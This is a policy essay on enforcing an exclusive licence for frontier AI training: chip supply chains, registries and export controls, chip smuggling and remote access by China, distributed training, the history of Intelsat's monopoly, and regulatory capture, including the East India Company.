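Making an AI chip starts with a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuits on a silicon disc called a wafer. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. A chipmaker then turns the wafers into processors and packages them with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed them data. Epoch AI tracks advanced wafers, packaging and HBM as the three critical components of AI chips, and TSMC supplies the first two to all the leading American designers.

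| Step | Leading companies | Governments with authority |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands, United States |
| Chip fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, AMD | United States |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX | The host country, and the United States for the chips inside |

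The United States has some authority at every step because it claims control over foreign products that depend on American technology. ASML's machines contain American parts, and TSMC uses American tools and software. Most of the chips also end up in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the American share of AI compute since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%.

Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips but has serious competitors. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, with as much combined computing power as 2 million of Nvidia's H100s. The H100, released in 2022, is the usual unit for comparing chips and is roughly the chip in the earlier examples. A licence that covered only Nvidia would leave these competitors in business.

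A licensor could cover all the companies that have advanced chips made at TSMC by making one body the only buyer of TSMC's advanced wafers. It would also have to deal with Samsung and Intel, which can make advanced chips. Taiwan would have to agree to the arrangement, which would give Taiwan a strong bargaining position.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only countries that accepted safeguards on frontier training could buy advanced chips. He thinks the agreement would need the active support of only a few governments, since the essential companies are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A licensor could use the same controls to keep chips from everybody except a licensee, though the agreement would not itself create a monopoly.

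Governments would first give each advanced chip a unique identifier and record its movements in a registry, from when it leaves the factory until it is destroyed. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start the registry.

The next phase would establish a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would have to account for it. Inspectors would visit sellers and data centres at random. A small random check can detect large losses but would probably miss small ones. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, checking 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 300 out of a million were missing, the chance would be 9%.

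In the third phase, manufacturers would build controls into the chips. A computer at a known place would check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less would show that the chip was no more than 500 kilometres away. Other features could limit how many chips a buyer can connect, disable a chip that stopped receiving signed approvals, or stop a training run from starting until several governments had authorised it.

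Finally, the members would refuse advanced chips to any country that stayed outside the safeguards.

Only parts of the system needed to enforce such a monopoly exist. The United States licenses chip exports, and officials have reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in to its AI chips from abroad* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. No international registry collects such information. The Chip Security Act, an American bill, would require location checks on exported chips. It had not become law by mid-November, when three House committee chairmen asked for it to be included in the annual defence bill, according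 to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*.

### Diverted chips

The closest real test of enforcement is the American effort to keep advanced chips out of China, which began in October 2022 and became stricter a year later. A domestic monopoly would be easier to enforce, because the licensor could inspect data centres and prosecute buyers, whereas selling the restricted chips is legal in China.

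Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That would be roughly a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

Epoch AI combined two methods. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had described as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims and raised it to allow for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by their estimated sales, which gave about 700,000.

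The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI guessed that about 25% had been detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but its range was 10% to 80%. The newsletter ChinaTalk reached a similar total, 452,000 H100-equivalents, but the two estimates are not fully independent. Both relied on an earlier analysis by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which had estimated about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024.

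Trade records provide separate evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

The largest prosecution concerns employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. The Justice Department accused them of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, including $510 million worth that it said reached China in April and May 2025. A much smaller case, involving a company called Hao Global and about 1,800 H100s, ended in a plea deal.

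Journalists have also investigated Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China. By mid-November 2026, the US Commerce Department had investigated the company but had not put it on the trade blacklist.

In 2024, Belfield could say that most assessments found chip diversion small and insignificant. Diverted chips are still a small share of the world's supply, but they make up a significant share of China's compute, at one third.

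### Licensed sales

American policy on legal chip sales to China has changed repeatedly. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with export controls, and China imported almost $18 billion worth before the US began requiring a licence for it in April 2025. The US lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted imports. By December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had helped persuade the Trump administration to reopen the market, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026).

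The new policy covered the H200, which has over six times the processing power of the H20, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the 2026 licensing rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. That many chips would give Chinese laboratories about four times the computing power that China could manufacture that year.

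Even with perfect inspections, a licensor could lose exclusivity by changing its mind about whom to supply. Because an H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, the US government may have offered to license more computing power in one rule than smugglers had moved by the end of 2025. Actual sales also depend on China. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips of all kinds there in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to Rest of World's *How Jensen Huang’s exit from Nvidia impacts China’s AI supply chain*.

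### Renting chips abroad

A developer can train on chips it doesn't own. Data centres in Southeast Asia rent Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, and until November 2026 American controls mostly covered shipments. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia row* reports that the Institute for Progress expects remote access to account for up to a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes these rentals.

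The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that allowing Chinese companies cloud access gives the US government a view of what they are doing, preserves American market share and leaves Washington the option of withdrawing that access later.

The Trump administration restricted them through a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on 16 November 2026 and that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already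 served such companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the final customer is. American-owned recipients are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data Centers* (2026). Those reports could become part of a registry.

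The limit is about 750 H100s for each data centre or group of linked data centres. In 90 days, that many chips could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations. This is less than an eighth of the compute used for GPT-4, so it is too little for a frontier run, but it is more than twice what MAGIC would permit outside its own laboratory. The rule is too new for anyone to know whether suppliers can reliably identify their customers' customers.

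### China's own chips

Restricting sales gives China more reason to make its own chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, and came close to Nvidia's total in China. But Nvidia's B300 does 6.75 times as much arithmetic as Huawei's best chip. David Feith, an advocate of export controls, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that in 2026 Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States.

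Memory supply, rather than factory capacity, may be limiting Huawei's production of AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could make tens of millions of Huawei processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI finds that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026. It expects Nvidia's lead to fall to 11 times by 2028, when the weaker performance of each Huawei chip will start to matter more. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

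That would still be enough for large training runs. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia runs on the company's own chips and has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. This is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. If Horinger's chips were as efficient as those in the earlier example, the site could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks. An American compute monopoly could not prevent such a run by withholding chips.

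### Training spread over many sites

One development Belfield fears is distributed training, which would let a developer spread a training run over many sites. Each group of chips works on different text, and the groups then combine their corrections to the weights, which normally requires very fast connections inside one data centre.

Suppose two distant sites train a model with a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each. Sending a full set of corrections over a link that carries 100 billion bits a second would take 160 seconds. If each training step took 10 seconds and the sites combined their results after every step, the chips would be idle most of the time.

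In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each group can take 500 steps alone before combining results. In the example, those steps would take 5,000 seconds, and combining the results would add only about 3% to that time. The researchers tested the method on small models. The following year the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a 10-billion-parameter model on machines spread over three continents, but the run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26.

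If the method works at the frontier, a developer could put 3,200 chips at each of ten sites instead of 32,000 at one. Each site would need about 4 or 5 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre, so it would stand out less than Horinger, whose capacity Epoch AI could estimate partly from satellite images. Distributed training would therefore make inspections of buildings much less useful. It would do little to defeat a registry that recorded every sale, because the developer would still have to obtain all 32,000 chips. The November rule partly accounts for distributed training by adding together the chips at linked data centres.

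### Whether computing power is the right thing to count

A chip's rated arithmetic speed is becoming a poorer guide to what it can do. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Its measure of capacity accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Nvidia exploited the same difference with the H20, reducing the chip's arithmetic speed to satisfy export controls but keeping its memory fast, so it was still good at running models.

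This affects training too, because separate machines can generate the many attempts that reinforcement learning needs, without the fast connections that pre-training depends on. As chips and training methods changed, a licensor would have to revise what it counted.

### The supplier's interest in selling more

A monopoly supplier would have the best records of where its chips went, and the licensor would probably depend on the supplier to police its customers. Nvidia already inspects some large installations. But a supplier earns the same from a chip whether or not the customer later diverts it.

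Customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion of Nvidia's revenue, or about 8%, in the three months to 26 July 2026, according to Observer. Nvidia lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States. Huang resigned in November after reports of a relationship with a Megaspeed executive. Observer reports that nobody has accused him or Nvidia of illegal sales.

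Penalties could change the supplier's incentives, but they would have to be large. If the supplier made $20,000 on each chip and investigators detected a quarter of diversions, the fine for ignoring diversions would have to exceed $80,000 a chip. If they detected a tenth, it would have to exceed $200,000. A licensor might hesitate to fine its only supplier that much for each of tens of thousands of chips.

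### How much leakage each purpose could tolerate

If a licensor sets a lower limit on the operations outsiders may run, it can tolerate fewer missing chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had the equivalent of about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. The table compares this stock with the number of H100s needed to reach each limit in 90 days.

| Limit on training outside the licence | H100s needed to reach it | Share of world stock |
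|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MAGIC) | 320 | 1 in 70,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 1 in 700 |
| 10^27 FLOP (Intelsat for AGI) | 320,000 | 1 in 70 |

A single buyer could defeat a ban as strict as MAGIC's. A dealer in China told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. Belfield's registry might reduce such sales, but it would have to account for millions of chips sold before it existed, and his random audits would probably miss a few hundred chips.

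A limit of 10^27 is much easier to enforce. The chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 could in principle complete two runs of that size in 90 days, but they are scattered among many owners. The largest case in Epoch AI's list, the Supermicro prosecution, involved the equivalent of about 141,000 H100s, less than half of what one such run would need.

A licensor that only wants to preserve a lead can tolerate losing many more chips. In the earlier example, a licensee with ten times its nearest rival's compute stayed 12 months ahead. The lead would shrink to about 10 months if smuggling raised the rival's compute by half, as Epoch AI's middle estimate implies for China, and to a little over 8 months if smuggling doubled it. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Epoch AI also doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to approach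 the compute of the largest American companies. Licensed exports could reduce the lead much further, and so could rentals, if the November rule fails.

Controls on compute are weakest against the use of existing models. Somebody with a copy of a model's weights can often run it on one or a few eight-chip servers, and no registry is likely to track every server. To prevent such use, the licensor would have to protect the weights themselves.

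Smuggling would hardly reduce the licensee's income, because somebody has already paid for each smuggled chip. Huawei's chips are a greater threat, since the licensee loses a sale whenever a customer chooses them. The licensor could ban Huawei's chips at home, but the licensee would have to compete with them elsewhere.

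## How Intelsat lost its monopoly

Even if a licensor could keep chips and weights away from outsiders, its monopoly would last only as long as the governments behind it wanted one. Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's AGI project, lost its monopoly partly because the United States stopped wanting one. The United States and its allies set up Intelsat in 1964 to own the satellites that would carry telephone calls and television between continents.

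*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) describes Intelsat's early years but does not cover the later ones in detail. It argues that Intelsat proved that several governments could build a commercially and strategically important technology together, and says Intelsat held a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade.

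### COMSAT and the fear of an AT&T monopoly

In the summer of 1960 AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, told the FCC that it planned a global satellite system. The satellites would fly at medium altitude and move across the sky, so the system would need many of them and expensive ground stations to track them. AT&T also had little commercial reason to serve poor countries, because most of the traffic ran between the United States and Europe.

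Kennedy administration officials had diplomatic and military reasons to oppose an AT&T monopoly, as well as the usual worry about prices. The administration wanted to reach poor countries, partly to win them over from the Soviet Union, and the State Department did not want a company negotiating with foreign governments on such a sensitive matter. The Defense Department preferred geostationary satellites, which orbit about 35,800 kilometres above the equator. Because they appear to stand still, simple and perhaps portable ground stations can use them.

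They disagreed about the alternative. Nicholas Katzenbach, who worked on the issue at the Justice Department, recalled that the FCC had proposed letting the telephone and telegraph carriers own the system (COMSAT History Project, *Interview with Nicholas Katzenbach*, 1985). Senator Estes Kefauver wanted public ownership. Kennedy's compromise was a private company under government supervision (Pelton, *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry*, 2025). Ten Democratic senators filibustered the bill until the Senate voted to end debate on 14 August 1962, the first time such a vote had succeeded since 1927 (*Turning Point*, a page of Senate history).

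The Communications Satellite Act created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT). Carriers such as AT&T received half the shares and the public bought the rest. Six of the 15 directors represented the carriers, six represented the public and the president appointed three. AT&T had lost the chance to run its own satellite system, but it owned part of the company that would run one. AT&T also owned cables that the satellites might replace, and The Harvard Crimson's *Really Free Enterprise* warned that this gave AT&T an interest in the old technology. The article also objected to spending another $44 million of public money on research that would directly help COMSAT.

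Katkin (2005) writes in *Communication Breakdown* that many members of Congress and administration officials expected satellite communication to be a natural monopoly. A satellite cost a lot to build and launch, but extra users cost little. Even so, the Act let the government authorise other systems if they were "required in the national interest" (U.S. Code, 2004). President Reagan used that clause 22 years after the Act was passed.

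### The interim agreements of 1964

The United States first hoped to sign a separate deal with each country, but the Europeans negotiated as a group and insisted on an international organisation. They had thought about threatening to build a rival system, but their technology was too far behind. The United States wanted to move quickly, before new Atlantic cables took the business, and in August 1964 it signed interim agreements with the Europeans, Canada, Japan and Australia. In return for favourable terms, it promised to negotiate permanent agreements later.

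Each member's votes depended on how much it was expected to use the system. The United States began with 60.1%, and the agreements guaranteed it at least 50.5%. On 14 kinds of major decision, it also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5%, so with their help the United States could then outvote all of Europe. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

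COMSAT held the American votes and managed the whole system. It had ordered the first satellite, Early Bird, before Intelsat existed. Early Bird went into orbit in April 1965 and could carry 240 telephone calls or one black-and-white television channel. Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, in time for 500 million people to watch the moon landing.

American policy protected Intelsat from competitors. Forethought's timeline includes a presidential directive of 1965 that prohibited the launch of other communications satellites from the United States. In 1971 the FCC told AT&T to make roughly equal use of cables and satellites across the Atlantic, according to GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996). (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, carries out investigations for Congress.)

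The cable rule shows that Intelsat never had full exclusivity in telephone service, because telephone companies, though not callers, could choose between cable and satellite. Intelsat came closer to exclusivity in live television between continents, which the cables of the time could not carry.

Whether Intelsat passed the test of control depends on whose purposes count. The United States wanted a global system open to every country, and the treaty called for one. The Europeans also wanted a real say in how the organisation worked, but the United States had more than half the votes and its own company managed the system.

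### The permanent agreements of 1973

Negotiations on permanent terms began in February 1969. The United States wanted to keep the ban on regional satellite systems, while other members wanted to be allowed their own. Japan and Australia drafted a compromise, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973.

| | Interim agreements (1964) | Permanent agreements (1973) |
|---|---|---|
| US votes | 60.1% at first, at least 50.5% | No more than 40% |
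| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Regional systems | Forbidden | Possible after a review |
| Voting | Weighted by use | One vote per country in the assembly, weighted by use on the board |

The new terms made it harder for one government to run the shared organisation for its own ends, but they also weakened its exclusivity by giving members a lawful way to set up competing systems.

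A member that wanted a separate international system first had to consult Intelsat, whose assembly could object if the system would cause "significant economic harm". The treaty did not define this phrase. The FCC found in a 1985 order that negotiators had chosen "significant" as a compromise between "substantial" and "any" (the Japanese space agency, JAXA, has published extracts of the order). Katkin doubts that Intelsat could have enforced an objection against a determined member.

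### Satellites outside Intelsat

The Soviet Union had not joined Intelsat, so it did not need permission to set up a separate system. In 1971 it founded Intersputnik with eight allies. Intelsat was meant to be the single global system, but this was only a minor breach of its exclusivity, because most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic and Intersputnik stayed small.

Canada launched the first domestic communications satellite in 1972, and the United States followed in 1974. These satellites mostly did not compete with Intelsat's international business. In 1981, however, the FCC let American, Canadian and Mexican domestic satellites carry some cross-border traffic that Intelsat could have carried.

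France and West Germany built an experimental satellite, Symphonie, but needed an American rocket to launch it in 1974. The United States agreed on condition that they did not use it commercially. Historians often give this condition as a reason why Europe developed its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Pelton instead attributes Ariane to the wish to sell launches to Intelsat. Once Europe had Ariane, the United States could no longer stop a European system by refusing to launch it.

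Intelsat approved Western Europe's Eutelsat in 1979, followed by Palapa in Southeast Asia and Arabsat in the Middle East. Governments in each region wanted these systems. Intelsat thought Eutelsat and Arabsat would take little or none of its traffic, and Palapa would link remote places that Intelsat could not serve economically. But Intelsat judged each proposal separately and had no numerical limit, so it could approve every rival as harmless while their combined effect grew.

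### The United States allows private rivals

In 1983 several American companies asked the FCC for permission to compete with Intelsat. They could make money by serving only the busiest routes. About two-thirds of Intelsat's circuits served the Atlantic region, according to the Cato Institute's *Great Satellite Shootout*, and Intelsat had to charge the same price for the same service everywhere.

Suppose Intelsat had 10,000 Atlantic circuits that cost $2,000 each to provide and 1,000 circuits elsewhere that cost $13,000 each. It would need to charge $3,000 for every circuit to cover its costs. A rival could offer Atlantic circuits for $2,500 and still make a profit. If the rival took half of the Atlantic customers, Intelsat would have to raise its price to about $3,800, even if it saved the full cost of serving those customers. More Atlantic customers would then leave. An AI licensee that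 promised every country cheap access at one price would have the same weakness.

On 28 November 1984 Reagan determined that the national interest required separate international systems. Two months later Intelsat adopted a resolution urging its members not to take part in any that linked the United States and Europe. Of its 109 members, only the United States did not support it. But Intelsat did not use its formal power to object, and the FCC went ahead.

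The FCC still had to decide how much harm to Intelsat the treaty allowed. It ruled that harm was significant only if Intelsat could not pay its investors even what they would earn on a risk-free investment, which protected Intelsat's solvency but very little of its monopoly. If government bonds paid 8%, for example, and satellite investors normally expected 14%, competitors could push Intelsat's return down to 9% without causing significant harm.

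The administration still barred the new companies from connecting to public telephone networks, which provided most of Intelsat's revenue. They could sell television transmission and private networks for businesses. The Cato Institute criticised this protection for Intelsat as groundless. The FCC gradually relaxed the restriction and planned to remove the last limits by January 1997.

Rene Anselmo founded PanAmSat in 1984, after struggling to get reasonably priced satellite transmission for his Spanish-language television network. In 1988 it launched the first private American satellite for international service. It still needed permission to operate in each country it served, and 71% of the organisations that owned Intelsat also regulated their national markets. Satellite companies told GAO that some countries licensed ground stations only if they used Intelsat's satellites. PanAmSat's predecessors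 sued COMSAT under antitrust law in 1989. The courts ruled that COMSAT was immune when it acted as a member of Intelsat, and in 1996 a judge dismissed the remaining claims for lack of evidence.

These obstacles did not preserve the monopoly for long. By 1999 more than 200 commercial geostationary satellites were in orbit, and Intelsat owned 17 of them.

### Fibre-optic cables

Intelsat lost more telephone business to cables than to other satellites. AT&T, which the 1962 Act had kept from running its own satellite system, completed the first fibre-optic cable across an ocean in 1988. Fibre carried far more calls than older cables and avoided the half-second delay and echoes of a satellite call. The number of countries with a fibre connection rose from 37 in 1988 to nearly 100 in 1996.

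By then cables carried three times as many ordinary telephone calls as satellites did between the United States and other countries, excluding Canada and Mexico. The FCC had spent years keeping private satellite companies out of the telephone market, but it dropped its rule on equal use of cables and satellites in 1988, partly because it thought Intelsat no longer needed the help.

The telephone companies wanted fibre, and many of them were also Intelsat's owners. They could therefore lose money on Intelsat and make it back on cables. GAO noted that this overlap may also have kept prices higher than they would have been with independent competitors.

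By 1996 Intelsat had lost its exclusivity but was still solvent. Its telephone business was still growing, because the market was growing faster than Intelsat's share was shrinking. It also still dominated television transmission across oceans, where a broadcaster might need to reach many places at once.

### Privatisation

Private satellite companies complained that Intelsat paid no taxes and was immune from lawsuits. Intelsat's managers complained that they had to serve every country and seek consensus among more than 140 members, while their competitors could choose their customers and change prices quickly. Both groups came to support privatisation.

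In 1996 GAO thought a complete sale was unlikely, because nearly all the members wanted some intergovernmental body to guarantee service. American pressure then increased. The House of Representatives passed a privatisation bill by 403 votes to 16 in 1998, but the Senate did not take it up. The United States led the campaign for privatisation within Intelsat, and in 1999 Intelsat's assembly decided to turn the organisation into a private company.

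In March 2000 Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which stopped Intelsat from expanding its American services until it met a list of conditions. If Intelsat missed the deadlines, it would lose most of its existing American business apart from basic telephone service and occasional television. Katkin points out that the Act left the treaty in force but put heavy pressure on the other members to privatise Intelsat the way Congress wanted.

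Intelsat's satellites passed to a private company in July 2001. Developing countries had worried that the company would drop them or raise their prices, so the members kept a small intergovernmental body to hold it to its promises. Investors bought the company for $5 billion in 2005, and it bought PanAmSat in 2006.

Intelsat passed the solvency test until the end, but by 2000 it was failing the control test. The United States had only about a fifth of the votes, yet it could dictate much of the outcome because Intelsat could not do without the American market.

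### How far the precedent supports an AI monopoly

Early Bird reached orbit 17 years before Eutelsat became the first regional system to operate, and 23 years before PanAmSat's first satellite. A licensor that wanted a monopoly only during the most dangerous period of AI development might be satisfied with half that time. MacAskill also intends his project to be temporary. Intelsat achieved its main aim, global coverage, within five years, and later losing its exclusivity did not undo that.

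But the treaty may have done little to keep foreign rivals out. The first American communications satellite flew in 1958, whereas Europe had none until 1974 and no rocket to launch its own until 1979. Eutelsat was operating in 1982. Intelsat's exclusivity in Europe therefore lasted about as long as Europe's dependence on American technology. By contrast, the best open-weight AI models are only months behind the leading models, and several come from China, which might not join a similar AI treaty.

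The case is better evidence that a monopoly can last within one country. AT&T had an experimental satellite, Telstar, in orbit in 1962 and had planned a global system, but for more than twenty years American policy kept it and other capable American companies from competing with Intelsat in space. The US government could likewise keep American AI developers from competing with a licensed monopoly for as long as it wanted.

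Forethought's report attributes Intelsat's eventual privatisation to competition and the end of the Cold War, which had given the United States its reason to court developing countries. The end of the Cold War cannot explain the 1984 decision, which came years earlier. By 1984 American policy had turned towards competition in telecommunications generally, and AT&T's break-up took effect that year. An AI monopoly would have to survive similar changes of policy. MacAskill's kill switches would not stop the United States from licensing a second American developer.

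Hadshar and MacAskill concede four differences between satellites and AGI:

- The benefits of AGI could be far larger. They put the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion. They think this could make agreement easier, since even a small share would be worth having.
- AGI would matter more to armed forces, so the United States might be less willing to share it.
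- Governments had paid for much of the early satellite research and had long experience of regulating telecommunications. Private companies lead AI development, and governments have less expertise in it.
- The United States depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands for advanced chips, whereas it could build satellites alone. This gives allies more bargaining power, but it could also make negotiations slower.

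They think Intelsat remains a useful model despite these differences, and they take no position on whether an international AGI project would be desirable.

Critics add that the technology would be hard to contain in a project shared by several governments. Intelsat gave its members free access to all its inventions and technical information, which was part of its appeal. An AGI project could share less, for instance by dividing up the encrypted weights as MacAskill proposes, but it would offer its members less than Intelsat did.

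Rivals to Intelsat were also easy to see, because they needed a rocket, radio frequencies, a position in orbit and permission for ground stations in every country they served. An AI developer needs none of these. A second satellite operator cost Intelsat revenue but did not endanger anyone, so governments could try competition and see how it went. If governments allowed a second AI developer and it released the weights of a dangerous model, withdrawing its licence would not restore the monopoly.

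## Whether companies or officeholders would control the licence

A licensor may lose control of a monopoly it still wants, whereas the United States stopped wanting Intelsat's. The licensee may come to write the terms of its own licence, or officials may use those terms to help friends and punish critics.

### How regulated companies gain control

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and usually get rules that suit them, because a favourable rule brings a few companies large gains and costs everyone else very little each. Suppose a generous pricing rule lets an AI licensee collect an extra $6 billion a year from 130 million households. Each household loses about $46 a year, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer or even reading the rule. The licensee could spend hundreds of millions of dollars defending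 the rule and still profit from it.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits, while farmers with lorries wanted high ones. The limits tended to be higher where more farms had lorries, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from road transport. In 1976 Sam Peltzman added that politicians also need consumers' votes, so a regulator will rarely give an industry everything it wants.

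Regulators also depend on companies for information, and a licensee would know far more than its regulator about how its chips were performing. In the earlier pricing example, a licensee that persuaded its regulator that chips last three years instead of five could collect an extra $2.7 billion in the first year. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole showed in 1991 how this dependence can corrupt an agency. If an official discovers that a company's costs are lower than it claims, the company would pay the official to keep quiet, up to the amount of profit it would lose if the official reported it.

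A company can reward an official with a later job instead of a bribe. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But officials can also impress future employers by being tough. Ed deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and found that those who left for private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively.

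An AI regulator would have trouble avoiding ties to the companies it oversees, since few people understand frontier training and most of them work for those companies. Under an exclusive licence, an official who wanted to return to frontier training would have only one possible employer in the country.

### What an exclusive licence changes

When an industry has several companies, each gains from the others' lobbying and has some reason to leave the work to them. If a weaker safety rule is worth $10 billion in total to five equal companies, none would spend more than $2 billion to get it. A sole licensee might spend up to $10 billion. Competing companies may also want different rules and lobby against each other.

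A regulator can learn from competitors too. Andrei Shleifer proposed in 1985 that regulators base each local monopoly's price on the costs of similar companies elsewhere. A water company that claimed it could not cut costs would then lose money if its neighbours had cut theirs. With a single AI licensee, the licensor would have no other licensee to compare it with. Foreign and open-weight developers would give the licensor some idea of what a model should cost, but not of whether the licensee had run its safety tests properly.

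The licensor can threaten to revoke the licence as a last resort, but that threat is less credible against a monopoly. Suppose the licensee skips some tests and exposes the public to an expected loss of $5 billion. If revoking the licence would leave customers without frontier AI for six months, at a cost of $40 billion, the licensor would do more harm by revoking it than by tolerating the violation. With four developers, customers could switch to the other three, and revoking one licence might cost only $2 billion.

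Fines are a more believable threat, but they can't be large enough to bankrupt the licensee. A licensee that is losing money could therefore violate its terms and expect the government to rescue it.

### The East India Company

The East India Company provided a test of these ideas for more than two centuries. On the last day of 1600, Elizabeth I granted it a 15-year monopoly, which James I later extended indefinitely. English merchants known as interlopers traded in Asia anyway, and many of the company's own employees traded there for themselves. In 1635 Charles I licensed a rival group led by Sir William Courten and took a share in it.

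After the revolution of 1688 the company had to win over Parliament as well as the Crown. It spent more than £80,000 on "special services", mostly in 1693, when it was seeking a new charter. The House of Commons investigated the payments as bribes and sent the company's former governor, Sir Thomas Cooke, to the Tower of London for refusing to explain them.

The interlopers' backers then outbid the company. In 1698 the government needed money after a long war with France. The old company offered to lend £700,000 at 4% interest. Its rivals offered £2 million at 8%, and Parliament gave them the exclusive right to the trade, starting when the old company's right expired. The old company bought £315,000 of the new company's stock and carried on trading. Competition hurt both companies, and by 1709 they had merged into a single monopoly, partly owned by the old company's shareholders, and lent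 the state another £1.2 million.

The merged company had supporters in Parliament. Historians estimate that around a quarter of the MPs who sat between 1768 and 1774 owned its stock at some point. Ministers also wanted its money, and after it gained control of Bengal's taxes in 1765, they made it pay the state £400,000 a year.

By 1772 the East India Company could not pay its debts. It had too much unsold tea, high military costs and large dividends to pay, and a banking crisis had cut off its credit. Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773 and limited its dividends until it repaid the loan. That year's Regulating Act created a governor-general in Bengal and required the company to show ministers its correspondence about the government of India. A separate law helped it sell its surplus tea in America, which led to the Boston Tea Party. The government left the monopoly in place because it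 depended on the company for tea duties and for control of Bengal.

In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed putting the East India Company under seven commissioners, all of them his political allies. Opponents said this would let Fox fill the company's valuable jobs, and George III persuaded the House of Lords to reject the bill. The following year William Pitt's government set up a Board of Control, which supervised the company but left most appointments to its directors.

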